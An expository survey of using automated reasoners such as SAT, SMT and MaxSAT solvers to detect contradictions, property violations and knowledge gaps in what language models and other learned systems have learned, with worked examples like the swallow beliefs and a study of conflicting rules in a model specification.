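# Using automated reasoning to find contradictions and gaps in learned knowledge, and to guide further learning

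## Learned systems, automated reasoners and the loop that joins them

A machine-learning system is a program whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing by hand. An automated reasoner starts from explicit statements and either draws the conclusions that follow from them or decides whether they can all be true together. *Synergies Between Machine Learning and Reasoning* (Baaj, Bouraoui and colleagues, 2024) compares the weaknesses of the two. Learning methods can handle raw text and images but typically offer no strong guarantees about their outputs. Reasoning methods are more transparent but depend on knowledge that somebody has carefully encoded in a formal language. One way to join them is to use a reasoner to check what a learned system has absorbed for contradictions, forbidden behaviour and missing knowledge, then use the results to choose what the system should learn next.

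### What a learned system stores

A neural network stores its knowledge as numbers, often billions of them, rather than as sentences, so researchers find out what it knows by querying it. In this line of work, a *belief* is a statement that a model treats as true or false, with a confidence between 0 and 1. Researchers infer both the belief and the confidence from the model's answers or scores. The term is used for convenience and doesn't imply that the model has a mind.

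The GPTKB project systematically questioned GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, and extracted about 100 million statements on 6.1 million entities, at a cost of more than $14,000. Its program asked for facts about one seed subject, in triples of subject, relation and object, then asked about every new name in the answers, and repeated the process. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) estimated the collection's accuracy at about 75%, well below what popular benchmarks had suggested, and listed inconsistency among its major problems. *GPTKB Studio* (2026), which describes a later tool that uses the same method, cautions that such a collection is only a lower bound on what a model holds, because the wording of the prompts affects which facts the model gives.

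Builders usually test a learned system by measuring its accuracy on held-out data, meaning examples they kept back from training. When two of the model's answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the test can detect the error only if it happens to include the question that the model gets wrong. Most tests do not, and facts that a test leaves out do not affect the model's score.

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 simple logic questions and grouped each into a family with four rewordings, such as a double negation or a passive sentence, whose correct answers follow from the original. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right in only 60.3% of the families. Having five chances to fail explains little of that drop, since independent errors at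 the original 1.1% rate would have left about 95% of the families fully correct. The model had more trouble with changes in logical form than with changes in grammar. Rewriting "if it is raining, the ground is wet" as "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining" cut consistency to 72.4%, while passive wording left it at 98.7%. The weakness varies considerably between models, as o4-mini, another OpenAI model, optimised for reasoning, got all five versions right in 96.9% of the families.

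Some models can also spot a contradiction unaided. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), the older GPT-4o flagged 15% of 380 deliberately contradictory sets of spatial relations, and o4-mini flagged 99%. Those sets were small, and the model was given each one in full. Finding two contradictory statements among 100 million is a different search problem, and it calls for dedicated programs.

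### The kinds of reasoner

A satisfiability solver, or SAT solver, takes a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and looks for an assignment of truth values that makes the formula true. For any one animal, the rule "no bird is a fish" becomes "not a bird, or not a fish". If no assignment works, the statements contradict one another. A formula with *n* variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, and computer scientists know no method that is fast on every formula. Solvers do much better in practice, however. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023) describes a breakthrough around the millennium that improved practical solving by orders of magnitude.

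True-or-false variables are a clumsy way to say that one meeting ends before another begins. Solvers for *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) add arithmetic and other theories, so a user can write a < b, b < c and c < a and learn that no three times satisfy all three conditions. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) uses the SAT solver CaDiCaL for relations between things and the SMT solver Z3 for schedules. Arithmetic also matters for reasoning about neural networks, which compute their outputs from weighted sums.

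A plain SAT solver can report that a set of statements cannot all be true, and *weighted MaxSAT* also finds which ones to give up. Each statement has a weight, and the solver picks the assignment of truth values that minimises the total weight of the statements it violates. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) uses a model's confidences as weights. For example, "a poodle is a dog" might have a weight of 0.9, the rule that dogs have tails 0.8, and "a poodle does not have a tail" 0.3. These three conflict, so the solver gives up the last, which has the lowest weight, and concludes that a poodle has a tail. A common variant, partial MaxSAT, marks some statements as *hard*, meaning that the solver may never give them up.

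*Ontology reasoners* work on rules about classes and relations, such as "every penguin is a bird" or "nothing is both a bird and a fish". They compute which classes contain which others, what follows for each individual, and whether any class cannot have members. The rules are written in description logics, which are deliberately limited fragments of first-order logic (the logic of "every" and "some"). Baaj and colleagues attribute the limits to a trade-off identified by Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque, that the more a language can express, the harder it is to compute what follows. Ontology reasoners suit knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples, as GPTKB does.

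A *proof checker* takes a proof that a person or another program has written in a formal language and confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. It checks only the statement as written, so somebody still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended problem. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) reports that when GPT-5 translated logic problems and proved the answers in a single pass, 98–99% of its output compiled, but this figure does not show whether the translations were faithful.

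A reasoner is *sound* if everything it reports as proved follows from the statements it was given, and *complete* if it can prove everything that follows from them. A sound reasoner can still derive false conclusions if it is given a false rule. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that never proves anything is sound and one that declares everything proved is complete. Designers usually insist on soundness and then make the reasoner as complete as is practical. An incomplete reasoner may give up or run out of time on some queries, which is not evidence that the statement doesn't follow.

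### Three findings and a loop

A reasoner can find *unwanted behaviour* in a learned system, which means that the system violates a property. A property is a requirement that the designers place on the system's outputs for a stated range of inputs. For example, a network that scores loan applications might be required never to lower the score when income rises and all else stays equal. A pair of applications that violates this property is a *counterexample*, and one counterexample is enough to show that the property does not hold.

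An *inconsistency*, or contradiction, is a set of beliefs and rules that cannot all be true. Designers don't need to foresee each contradiction. The rules can be as general as "nothing is both a bird and a fish", and the reasoner finds where the model's answers conflict with them.

A *knowledge gap* is a statement that the model should be able to settle but does not. Gu and Chen found that GPT-5.4, with its reasoning setting on high, answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions about "all" and "some", although all 119 had a definite answer. With the setting off, it did so only 5 times. An "unknown" answer is correct, and not a gap, when the given premises neither prove nor refute the statement. Salla and colleagues keep a separate label for such questions.

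A small example, adapted from Kassner and colleagues, has enough in it to exercise most of the methods in this field. A model holds three beliefs about the swallow:

- a swallow is a bird (confidence 0.9);
- a swallow is a fish (0.6);
- a swallow has gills (0.7).

The rules are that no bird is a fish, every fish has gills, and no bird has gills.

Findings are useful when they lead to changes, so the work runs in a loop. Beliefs and rules are expressed in logic, a reasoner checks them, the statements at fault are located, and the result is fed back before the next round. Salla and colleagues implemented this loop with existing language models. Their benchmark has 390 case files, each with a set of premises and five to eight related questions. After every answer, the model restates its commitment in logic, and a solver checks it against the premises and the earlier commitments. If they conflict,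 the solver returns a set of commitments that already contradict one another, and the model gets a few attempts at a revision, preferably by changing the latest answer rather than retracting earlier ones. The share of case files whose answers could all be true together rose from 0.56 to 0.94. The models did not achieve this by answering "unknown" more often, as the share of such answers stayed at 17–19%. However, the language model translates its own answers into logic, and the solver cannot detect mistakes in that translation.

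In that system, the feedback edits answers but does not change the model's weights. Other loops use the reasoner's findings in training, as new examples, penalties or rewards. In the counterexample-guided loop, for example, engineers add each failure to the training data and train the model again. Faults can guide either kind of correction because they carry information about where to look. Bridewell (2004), in *Science as an Anomaly-Driven Enterprise*, argues that an observation that contradicts a theory "pinpoints the error site" and narrows the search for a repair, because the repair must explain the odd case without losing what the theory already explained.

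### Where the idea comes from

People built such loops for hand-written rules decades before language models existed. Shapiro (1981), in *An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts*, described a program that learns a logical theory from examples, following Karl Popper's account of science as conjecture and refutation. When the theory implies something false, the program finds a hypothesis responsible and discards it. When the theory cannot derive something true, the program adds more specific versions of hypotheses it discarded earlier. Shapiro's thesis, published as *Algorithmic program debugging* (1983), applied similar thinking to faulty programs, with a debugger that uses the programmer's answers about intermediate results to locate the faulty code. In logic programming, according to *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging* (Caballero, Riesco and Silva, 2017), a debugging session can start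 from either a *wrong answer* or a *missing answer*.

*Learning as Knowledge Integration* (Murray, 1995), from the University of Texas at Austin, studies what happens when someone adds a fact to a large body of existing knowledge. The test bed was a botany knowledge base that held about 180,000 facts on 30,000 concepts, according to the same university's *The Botany Knowledge Base*. Murray's program, KI, selects the existing knowledge relevant to the new fact, infers the consequences, and then adapts either the new fact or the existing knowledge. The selection is necessary because a chain of inference from a new fact to an old belief can be arbitrarily long. Murray calls the inconsistencies and gaps that this process exposes "learning opportunities".

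A dialogue at the start of the thesis shows what the phrase means. A teacher tells a student that a waxy layer, the cuticle, covers the leaf. The student knows that the material keeps gases in, infers that the cuticle limits water loss, and asks whether stems, fruits and flowers have one too, which they do. But a layer that keeps gases in also keeps carbon dioxide out, and without carbon dioxide the leaf should starve. The teacher replies that the leaf survives. The student then asks whether the surface might have openings, and so learns about stomata, the pores through which leaves exchange gas. The contradiction helped the student locate a missing fact, and no beliefs about the cuticle had to be deleted.

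At the same university, Raymond Mooney's group worked on *theory revision*, the repair of an imperfect rule base using examples. Mooney's *Automated Knowledge-Base Refinement* describes FORTE, a program that tries to prove every example from the current rules. If it cannot prove a positive example, some rule is too narrow, and every rule that failed during the attempt becomes a candidate for loosening. If it can prove a negative example, some rule is too broad, and only the rules used in that proof become candidates for tightening. FORTE tries the relevant changes on each candidate, keeps the one that most improves accuracy over all the examples, and repeats until the rules fit or no change helps. It corrected all 23 distinct faulty programs that the group collected from students, though these were short textbook exercises and FORTE had between 35 and 121 labelled examples for each task.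 The group also tested an expert rule base for recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. It had 11 rules and proved none of the 106 examples to be promoters, although half of them were. It therefore scored 50%, and every error was a gap, a promoter that the rules failed to recognise.

The ABC system from the University of Edinburgh defines both kinds of fault by what a theory can prove. Urbonas, Bundy and colleagues (2020), in *The Use of Max-Sat for Optimal Choice of Automated Theory Repairs*, start with a theory and two lists of observations, one of statements known to be true and the other of statements known to be false. The theory is *incompatible* with the observations if it proves something on the false list, and *insufficient* if it fails to prove something on the true list. To detect insufficiency, the system must treat a failed search for a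 proof as showing that no proof exists, so the theories are written in Datalog, a rule language simple enough that the search always ends, given enough time and memory.

Repairing a contradiction means blocking an unwanted proof, which shrinks the set of things the theory can prove and can therefore create a gap. Filling a gap enlarges that set by unblocking a wanted proof, so it can introduce a contradiction. For example, suppose a theory states that all birds fly, all birds have feathers, penguins are birds, Tweety is a penguin and Polly is a bird. It proves that Tweety flies, which contradicts observation. Deleting "penguins are birds" blocks that proof, but the theory can then no longer prove that Tweety has feathers. ABC proposes ten repairs for this theory, and a filter based on partial MaxSAT discards all but one. The remaining repair divides birds into normal and abnormal, puts penguins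 among the abnormal, and lets only normal birds fly. The repaired theory still proves that Tweety has feathers and that Polly flies.

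## How learned knowledge and rules are written in logic

ABC starts from a theory already written in Datalog. A trained model comes with no such theory, so researchers first have to turn what it has learned into statements. They have four main ways to do this: writing out a network's arithmetic, asking a language model questions, taking the best-scoring predictions of a knowledge-graph model, or translating text into formulas. The first is close to exact, but the others add errors that a reasoner cannot distinguish from the model's own.

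### Writing out a network's arithmetic

Many networks consist mostly of ReLU (rectified linear) units. Each unit computes a weighted sum *z* of its inputs, then outputs max(0, *z*). An SMT solver handles weighted sums directly, and the maximum splits into two cases: either *z* ≥ 0 and the output is *z*, or *z* < 0 and the output is 0. Writing every unit this way gives a formula whose solutions are the network's possible input-output pairs.

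In a toy version of the loan-scoring network, the income *x*, in tens of thousands, feeds two units that output max(0, *x* − 1) and max(0, *x* − 3), and the score is the first output minus twice the second. To check the property that the score never falls when income rises, an engineer writes the network down twice, once for *x* and once for a higher income *x*′, adds the statement that the second score is lower, and asks the solver for a solution. When *x* is at least 3, the units output *x* − 1 and *x* − 3, so the score is (*x* − 1) − 2(*x* − 3) = 5 − *x*, which falls as *x* rises. The solver can therefore return *x* = 3 and *x*′ = 4, with scores of 2 and 1, as a counterexample. If no solution existed, that would prove the property for every income.

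Engineers can also express the two cases in an optimisation program, using a variable *d* that is either 0 or 1. If *z* always lies between a negative number *L* and a positive number *U*, the inequalities *y* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ *z*, *y* ≤ *Ud* and *y* ≤ *z* − *L*(1 − *d*) make the output *y* equal *z* when *d* = 1 and 0 when *d* = 0. A network with *n* units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, and much of a verifier's speed comes from ruling out most of them early.

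The formula describes exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers. Units with curved outputs don't split into linear cases, so they need approximations. A larger difficulty is stating the property to be proved. Nobody can write "the picture shows a pedestrian" as inequalities over pixel values, so engineers settle for something like "no change of less than 1% to any pixel of this picture alters the label". A proof then covers only slight variations of that one picture, not pictures of other pedestrians.

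### Reading beliefs from answers

Large language models are far too big to write out as inequalities over their weights, and those inequalities would not refer to concepts such as swallows. Researchers instead put a statement to the model as a yes/no question and compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word. If "Is a swallow a fish?" gets 0.45 for "yes" and 0.30 for "no", with the rest spread over other words, the statement "a swallow is a fish" is assigned a confidence of 0.45/0.75 = 0.6. When only the text of the answer is available, researchers use that text. Salla and colleagues record the statement if the answer is "entailed", its negation if the answer is "contradicted", and nothing if the answer is "unknown", so an "unknown" can never cause a conflict.

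Probabilities are harder to interpret when a sentence has many acceptable endings. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model. The model assigns "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 as the ending of a sentence about what a computer is not, and about 0.00003 as the ending of a sentence about what a computer is. As degrees of belief, both numbers would mean "almost certainly false", yet a computer is not an airplane. The first number is low because dozens of other words would fit just as well. The paper corrects for this by multiplying the word's odds by an estimate of the number of plausible endings, about 53 in the first case and 61 in the second. It reports corrected values of 0.58 and 0.001, but the formula it prints gives roughly 0.23 and 0.002. The first value is higher in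 both calculations, but with a cut-off at 0.5, the model would count as believing that a computer is not an airplane only under the reported values.

Richardson and colleagues also point out that models can satisfy some rules by chance. "Not both a bird and a fish" is true in three of the four possible combinations, so a model that gives every statement a probability of 0.5 satisfies it with probability 0.75. They therefore score a model by how far it improves on chance. If the two swallow beliefs are independent, the probability that the rule holds is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46, which is worse than chance.

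The typical error on this route is sensitivity to wording, as Gu and Chen's reworded logic questions showed. A natural remedy is to ask several times and keep the stable answers. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024) measured that stability in 26 models in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* They took a model's answer to a question, offered it again in 20 multiple-choice versions with three random distractors and an "unsure" option, and counted how often the model picked it. Models that were more consistent in their correct answers also tended to be more consistent in their wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.78 when the prompt included four worked examples. Larger models were more consistent even when wrong. Repeated questioning therefore filters out answers that depend on phrasing but keeps consistent errors. That can help a reasoner, because a false belief that changes with every wording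 is hard to compare with other beliefs.

### Taking triples from a ranking

A knowledge-graph model learns from known triples to score new ones. TransE, an early and simple example, represents each entity and relation as a list of numbers. It adds the subject's numbers to the relation's and scores the triple by how close the sum is to the object's numbers. To get statements from the model, a researcher fixes a subject and a relation, such as "Marie Curie" and "born in", scores every entity in the graph as the object, and keeps the top few or everything above a threshold. An ontology reasoner accepts the resulting triples as they are.

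The cut-off for which ranked answers to keep causes most of the trouble. If the researcher keeps the top three birthplaces and the ontology allows one per person, the reasoner will report a contradiction for everybody, including people whose correct birthplace ranked first. Keeping only the top answer avoids this but creates a different error. Some answer always ranks first, even when the question has no answer, so the model appears to assign spouses to people who never married. A low score also can't be read as a denial, because knowledge graphs record few negative facts, and a triple missing from the graph may be false or just unrecorded.

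### Translating text into formulas

Much of what people want to check exists only as prose, such as a model's explanations, a policy or a list of requirements. A language model usually translates this prose into logic. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes choosing a vocabulary from translating sentences into it, two tasks that earlier work often treated as one.

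Their example is "Every student passed some exam". One translation is ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y))), where ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". Another uses a single predicate, PassedSomeExam(x), and a third introduces grades and requires a sufficient one. All three are defensible, but only the third can express anything about grades, and the second cannot express which exam a student passed. Mixing vocabularies can also hide contradictions. If one sentence is translated as PassedSomeExam(Ann) and another as a formula stating that there is no exam y with Passed(Ann, y), a solver finds no conflict unless somebody adds a rule that connects the two predicates.

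Sentences can be ambiguous even with a fixed vocabulary. "Every student read a book" may mean that each read some book or that there is one book they all read. A formula can also misstate a sentence whose meaning is clear. *Quizzing the Translation* (Suo and Emami, 2026) calls a formula overstated if it asserts more than the sentence and understated if it asserts less. In its example of overstatement, "Holding companies hold several companies" becomes a claim that every holding company holds every company. An overstated belief can create a false contradiction by conflicting with statements that the model's original belief allowed, while an understated one can hide a real violation of a rule.

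*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines the same two requirements for specifications. A formula is sound if the user intended every behaviour it admits, and complete if it admits every behaviour the user intended. No program can fully check either requirement, because only the user knows what they intended.

#### How accurate the translations are

Models have become much more accurate at translating mathematics into formal logic within a year. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had models translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into the language of Lean, a widely used proof checker. GPT-5.2, working in one attempt without tools, produced an acceptable translation for 21% of them. Under the same conditions, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each reached 83%, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. Two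 reviewers, one of them Opus 5.5, later classified only 4 of these two models' 54 rejected translations as real errors and attributed the rest to mistakes by the judge or defective textbook statements. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations. The true success rates are still probably closer to the share of translations that compiled, 94% and 96%, than to 83%. Both models may have seen the textbooks in training, since the books are public.

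Compiling alone is a poor test of whether a translation is accurate. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 tools, including feedback from Lean, 87% of its translations compiled but only 58% passed the judges. One failed translation was of a textbook statement that a nonempty set of matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition of the translated statement. That set does not contain the identity matrix, so the translated statement is false.

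For everyday sentences, the evidence comes from weaker models, and the reference translations are unreliable. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked two standard datasets by hand. They found wrong formulas in 42.5% of the entries they examined in FOLIO, which experts wrote, and in 42% of those in MALLS, which GPT-4 generated. The best of three models, Gemma 4 31B, was given the vocabulary and scored 50.9% on FOLIO and 66% on MALLS against the original formulas. Against the corrected formulas, it scored 74.2% and 86%, and on unambiguous sentences alone, 82.7% and 93.9%. Suo and Emami found errors in only about 11% of 150 FOLIO premises. The two error rates may be compatible, because a FOLIO entry contains several sentences. At an 11% error rate per sentence, a five-sentence story would have at least one error about 44% of the time.

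Suo and Emami audited 434 translations by GPT-4.1 and the small Qwen2.5-7B and confirmed 29 errors, about 7%, of which 14 were mismatched vocabulary. Their results differ from those of Brunello and colleagues partly because they accepted any faithful translation, whereas Brunello and colleagues required logical equivalence with one reference formula. Choosing the vocabulary is a separate source of failure. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) introduced tests that score it separately from translation, and Suo and Emami report that leading conversational models in that work were over 90% accurate once the vocabulary was fixed.

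Small models have difficulty writing full formal proofs. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model rarely wrote Lean proofs that compiled, but could write single steps as formulas for a prover to check (*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*).

#### Catching bad translations

One way to check a translation is to turn the formula back into English and compare it with the original. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tried this on rules about who may do what in a computer system. Of the 31 errors that remained, 18 recorded a permission or duty only as membership of a group, and back-translation caught 17 of those. It missed errors that dropped a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording.

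In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a model translates each requirement into logic five times, and a solver compares the translations. Disagreement marks the requirement as ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence, because five samples from one model can share a misreading. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* used a cruder check that flagged any problem for which a model proved both "true" and "false".

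*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks translations into logic without using a language model. A hand-built grammar of English generates the possible readings of a sentence, and the Z3 solver tests whether the proposed formula is equivalent to one of them. On 1,000 long sentences paired with subtly altered formulas, this method rejected every formula, while Qwen2.5-7B as a judge rejected half. When a reasoner was given only translations certified this way, all of its answers on three benchmarks were correct. But it answered only between 25.5% and 70.2% of the questions, because a single uncertified premise blocks a whole problem. The grammar also allows readings that hardly any speaker would intend, such as "no A is P" for "some A is not P".

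### Where the rules come from

Beliefs conflict only when combined with rules, which sentences seldom state. In their survey, Brunello and colleagues treat these background rules, such as "no cube is a tetrahedron", as a separate part of any formalisation, and note that most datasets leave that part empty.

Experts can write the rules by hand, as they do for medical and biological ontologies. These rules tend to be precise, but writing them is slow, and topics nobody has covered stay unchecked.

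Researchers often take everyday knowledge from existing collections. ConceptNet is a network of common-sense assertions, many from volunteers, such as "a dog is an animal". WordNet arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. Kassner and colleagues used both to build the rules for BeliefBank. Neither collection contains many statements like "nothing is both a bird and a fish", so Kassner and colleagues approximated them by assuming that sibling classes, those with the same parent, exclude each other. This works well for animals, because biologists define species and families not to overlap. It fails for roles and occupations, because "swimmer" and "musician" may both sit under "person" even though many people are both.

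The laws of arithmetic, such as those for ordering times, and the laws of probability have no exceptions. For example, the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, and "rain and wind" can't be more likely than "rain". But a researcher can still misapply these laws. "The home team wins" and "the home team loses" look like a statement and its negation, but a match can also end in a draw, so a model can assign them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 without contradiction.

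Programs can also mine rules from data by looking for patterns in a knowledge graph, such as "a person born in a city of some country is a citizen of that country", and counting how often each one holds. If this pattern applies to 1,000 people and 900 have the matching citizenship, the rule has a confidence of 0.9. The other 100 may be exceptions or people whose citizenship nobody recorded, and the count doesn't distinguish between them. A rule mined from a model's training data can also repeat an error the model learned from that data, in which case checking the model against the rule won't expose the error.

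The easiest source of rules is the model itself. A researcher can ask it whether every bird is an animal and treat a "yes" as a rule. This works for any topic the model can discuss, and a conflict between the model's general beliefs and its beliefs about particular things is a real inconsistency. But such a rule is also just a belief, and may be wrong as easily as the particular beliefs it conflicts with. It therefore makes sense to give the rule a weight, so that a MaxSAT solver can drop it, instead of making it a hard constraint.

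### Rules that are only usually true

"Birds fly" is a reasonable generalization but a bad rule, because some birds can't fly. Suppose a model assigns 0.95 to "a penguin is a bird" and 0.7 to "a penguin cannot fly". Both statements are true. If "every bird flies" is a hard rule, the reasoner reports a contradiction, and resolving it means dropping one of the true statements. Giving the rule a weight doesn't necessarily help. If the weight is 0.8, a weighted MaxSAT solver drops "a penguin cannot fly", which has a lower weight, and wrongly concludes that penguins fly. ABC's repair of the Tweety theory solves this by applying the rule only to normal birds, but then a person or another system has to identify the abnormal ones.

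False alarms matter more as models improve. Zhang and colleagues show this for a judge of translations, and the same arithmetic applies to a set of rules. Suppose a check wrongly flags 10% of correct items and misses 10% of faulty ones. If 30% of the items are faulty, 79% of the flags point to real faults, but if only 1% are faulty, 8% do. Rules that worked well for cleaning up a weak model may therefore flag mostly legitimate exceptions in a strong one.

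### Conflicts between written rules for AI behaviour

Rules can also contradict one another before any model is involved. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) searched its August 2026 version for rules that no response could satisfy together. They call two rules inconsistent if both have the same level of authority, some feasible situation triggers both, and no behaviour satisfies both when they are read with the surrounding text. They require equal authority because the document ranks its sections, so a higher-ranked rule overrides a lower-ranked one when the two conflict.

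The team left the rules in English, arguing that formal translation loses exceptions and the differences between "may", "should" and "must". They used a language model to split the document into 405 rules, each with a condition, a required behaviour, and any relevant examples and exceptions. Comparing every pair would have taken more than 80,000 checks, so they grouped related rules into 32 sets of 5 to 26. Claude Opus 5 checked each set for conflicts five times. To report a conflict, it had to describe a concrete situation, argue that no response could satisfy both rules, and explain why the context did not resolve the conflict.

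This produced 13 candidates, and two human reviewers upheld five of them, at a total cost of about $56. In one, a user asks for explanatory comments on code that contains a syntax error, and wants only code back. Under one rule, the assistant should change only what the user asked it to change, and under another, the code should run. In another, a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" for automatic processing. The assistant should add no comment, but it should also point out false premises. OpenAI's developers responded positively to the reports and began internal discussions.

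Most apparent conflicts disappeared on further reading. When the team dropped the requirement for a situation and two arguments, the same model reported 221 conflicts in the same sets of rules, of which only three were valid. The others were often resolved by an exception elsewhere in the document, a worked example, the ranking of authorities, or a response that satisfied both rules. One simpler method reported that permission to transform a user's text conflicted with the bans on certain content, but the passage on transformation says the permission still applies in such cases. Giving the model the whole document in one prompt produced 16 candidate conflicts, none of them valid.

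A language model used as a verifier is neither sound nor complete, so the search cannot show that the other rules are consistent. One of the five upheld conflicts also fits the paper's own definition poorly. In that case, a parent who has put a child at risk asks for reassurance that she is not "a bad mom". One rule permits the assistant to be polite to avoid worsening worries about self-image, and another forbids flattery. Because the first rule only permits politeness, an assistant that declined to give the reassurance would break neither rule.

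## Finding contradictions in what a model says

If a model's beliefs and the rules are both written in logic, a solver can test whether they can all be true together. It makes sense to run this test before drawing other conclusions from the beliefs, because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. *Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Nentidis, Akasiadis and colleagues, 2025) points out that even an insignificant contradiction therefore makes reasoning over a whole knowledge graph uninformative, including about facts unrelated to the contradiction.

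### Extracting minimal conflicts

The solver checks whether any assignment of truth values can satisfy all the beliefs and rules together. If none can, the set contains a contradiction, but the solver has not shown where. The set may contain thousands of beliefs, so a program has to narrow it down to a minimal conflict.

The simplest way to find a minimal conflict is deletion. The program takes out one belief and runs the solver again. It leaves the belief out if the remaining statements are still inconsistent, and puts it back if they have become consistent. Once it has tried every belief, the ones that remain form a minimal conflict.

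In the swallow example, the model believes that a swallow is a bird, is a fish and has gills. With the three rules held fixed, the program proceeds as follows:

- It removes "bird". A fish with gills breaks no rule, so "bird" goes back in.
- It removes "fish". A bird with gills breaks the rule that no bird has gills, so "fish" stays out.
- It removes "gills". A bird on its own breaks no rule, so "gills" goes back in.

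The result is the conflict {bird, gills}. If the program starts by removing "gills" instead, it ends with {bird, fish}. These are the only two conflicts, since "fish" and "gills" are compatible.

To find every conflict, it is better to remove each member of the first one, {bird, gills}, in turn and search the remaining beliefs than to try different orders at random. This works because one minimal conflict never contains another, so any further conflict must lack at least one member of the first. Without "bird" the remaining beliefs are consistent, and without "gills" the search finds {bird, fish}. Finding one conflict by deletion takes only about one solver call per belief, but the number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of beliefs. Nentidis and colleagues report that exhaustive searches do not scale to large knowledge graphs.

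If the rules may be wrong, the program can treat them as removable too. The swallow then has three minimal conflicts, because "bird" and "fish" clash in two ways. The rule "no bird is a fish" directly excludes being both, and the two labels also clash because every fish has gills and no bird does. Dropping "no bird is a fish" would therefore not make the beliefs consistent.

In the survey's example, Bob is a person and Robby is a robot that belongs to him. An extraction error adds the triple "Bob belongs to Robby". One minimal conflict consists of that triple, the fact that Bob is a person, the rule that only equipment can belong to anyone, and the rule that no person is equipment. Removing any one of the four resolves it. A second conflict arises because Robby is equipment and so cannot own anything.

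For large graphs, some programs check the facts about each individual separately, together with the rules. This is much faster but can miss conflicts. Suppose the graph states that Bob is a person, that Bobby belongs to Robby, and that Bob and Bobby are the same. The first fact is grouped with Bob and the second with Bobby, so neither group contains both, and the program misses the conflict between them. Conflicts in knowledge graphs can also be used for training, as in the retraining method ReasonKGE.

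### Counting errors without an answer key

True statements cannot contradict one another, so if the rules are true, every conflict contains at least one false belief, even if nobody knows which one. The number of false beliefs the model holds is therefore at least the size of the smallest set that includes at least one belief from every conflict.

For the swallow, the bound is 1, because "bird" appears in both conflicts. The true number of errors is 2, since a swallow is not a fish and has no gills. The smallest set contains only "bird", which is the model's only true belief. The bound gives the minimum number of errors, but identifying the wrong beliefs requires further information, such as the model's confidences.

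A MaxSAT solver can compute the lower bound on the number of false beliefs. If every belief has a weight of 1 and the rules are hard constraints, the solver finds the fewest beliefs that must be dropped to satisfy the rules. When this is too slow, a program can count conflicts that share no beliefs. Each of these conflicts contains at least one false belief, so a model with one such conflict for each of 1,000 animals has made at least 1,000 errors.

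The bound can fail if a rule has exceptions, as "every bird flies" does, or if the translation into logic misstates a belief. It is also often far below the true number of errors, because false beliefs can agree with each other. For example, a model that believes a swallow is a fish, believes it has gills, and denies that it is a bird makes three errors that don't conflict with each other.

### The violation rate

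The number of conflicts tends to grow with the number of questions, so researchers often report a rate instead of a count. Kassner and colleagues write each rule as a condition and a conclusion. They calculate the violation rate by dividing the number of violated rules by the number of rules whose condition the model believes.

The swallow rules become "if it is a bird, it is not a fish", "if it is a fish, it has gills" and "if it is a bird, it has no gills". The model's beliefs meet all three conditions but violate the first and third rules, so the violation rate is 2/3, or 67%. Kassner and colleagues also write each exclusion rule in reverse, which adds "if it is a fish, it is not a bird" and "if it has gills, it is not a bird". The same beliefs violate both of these, so the rate rises to 4/5, or 80%. Violation rates are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same rules,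 written in the same way.

*A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) explains why the calculation divides only by the rules whose condition the model believes. The paper also defines a global rate, the share of all examples in which the model violates any rule. A model can lower that rate by avoiding the conditions, because a rule whose condition is false is trivially satisfied.

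A model can still lower the corrected rate by believing less. Suppose the swallow model stops believing that a swallow is a bird and changes nothing else. Of the three original rules, only "if it is a fish, it has gills" now applies, and the model satisfies it. Its violation rate falls from 67% to 0%, although it has lost its one true belief and kept both false ones. Similarly, a model that answers "no" to every question believes none of the rules' conditions, so it violates no rules.

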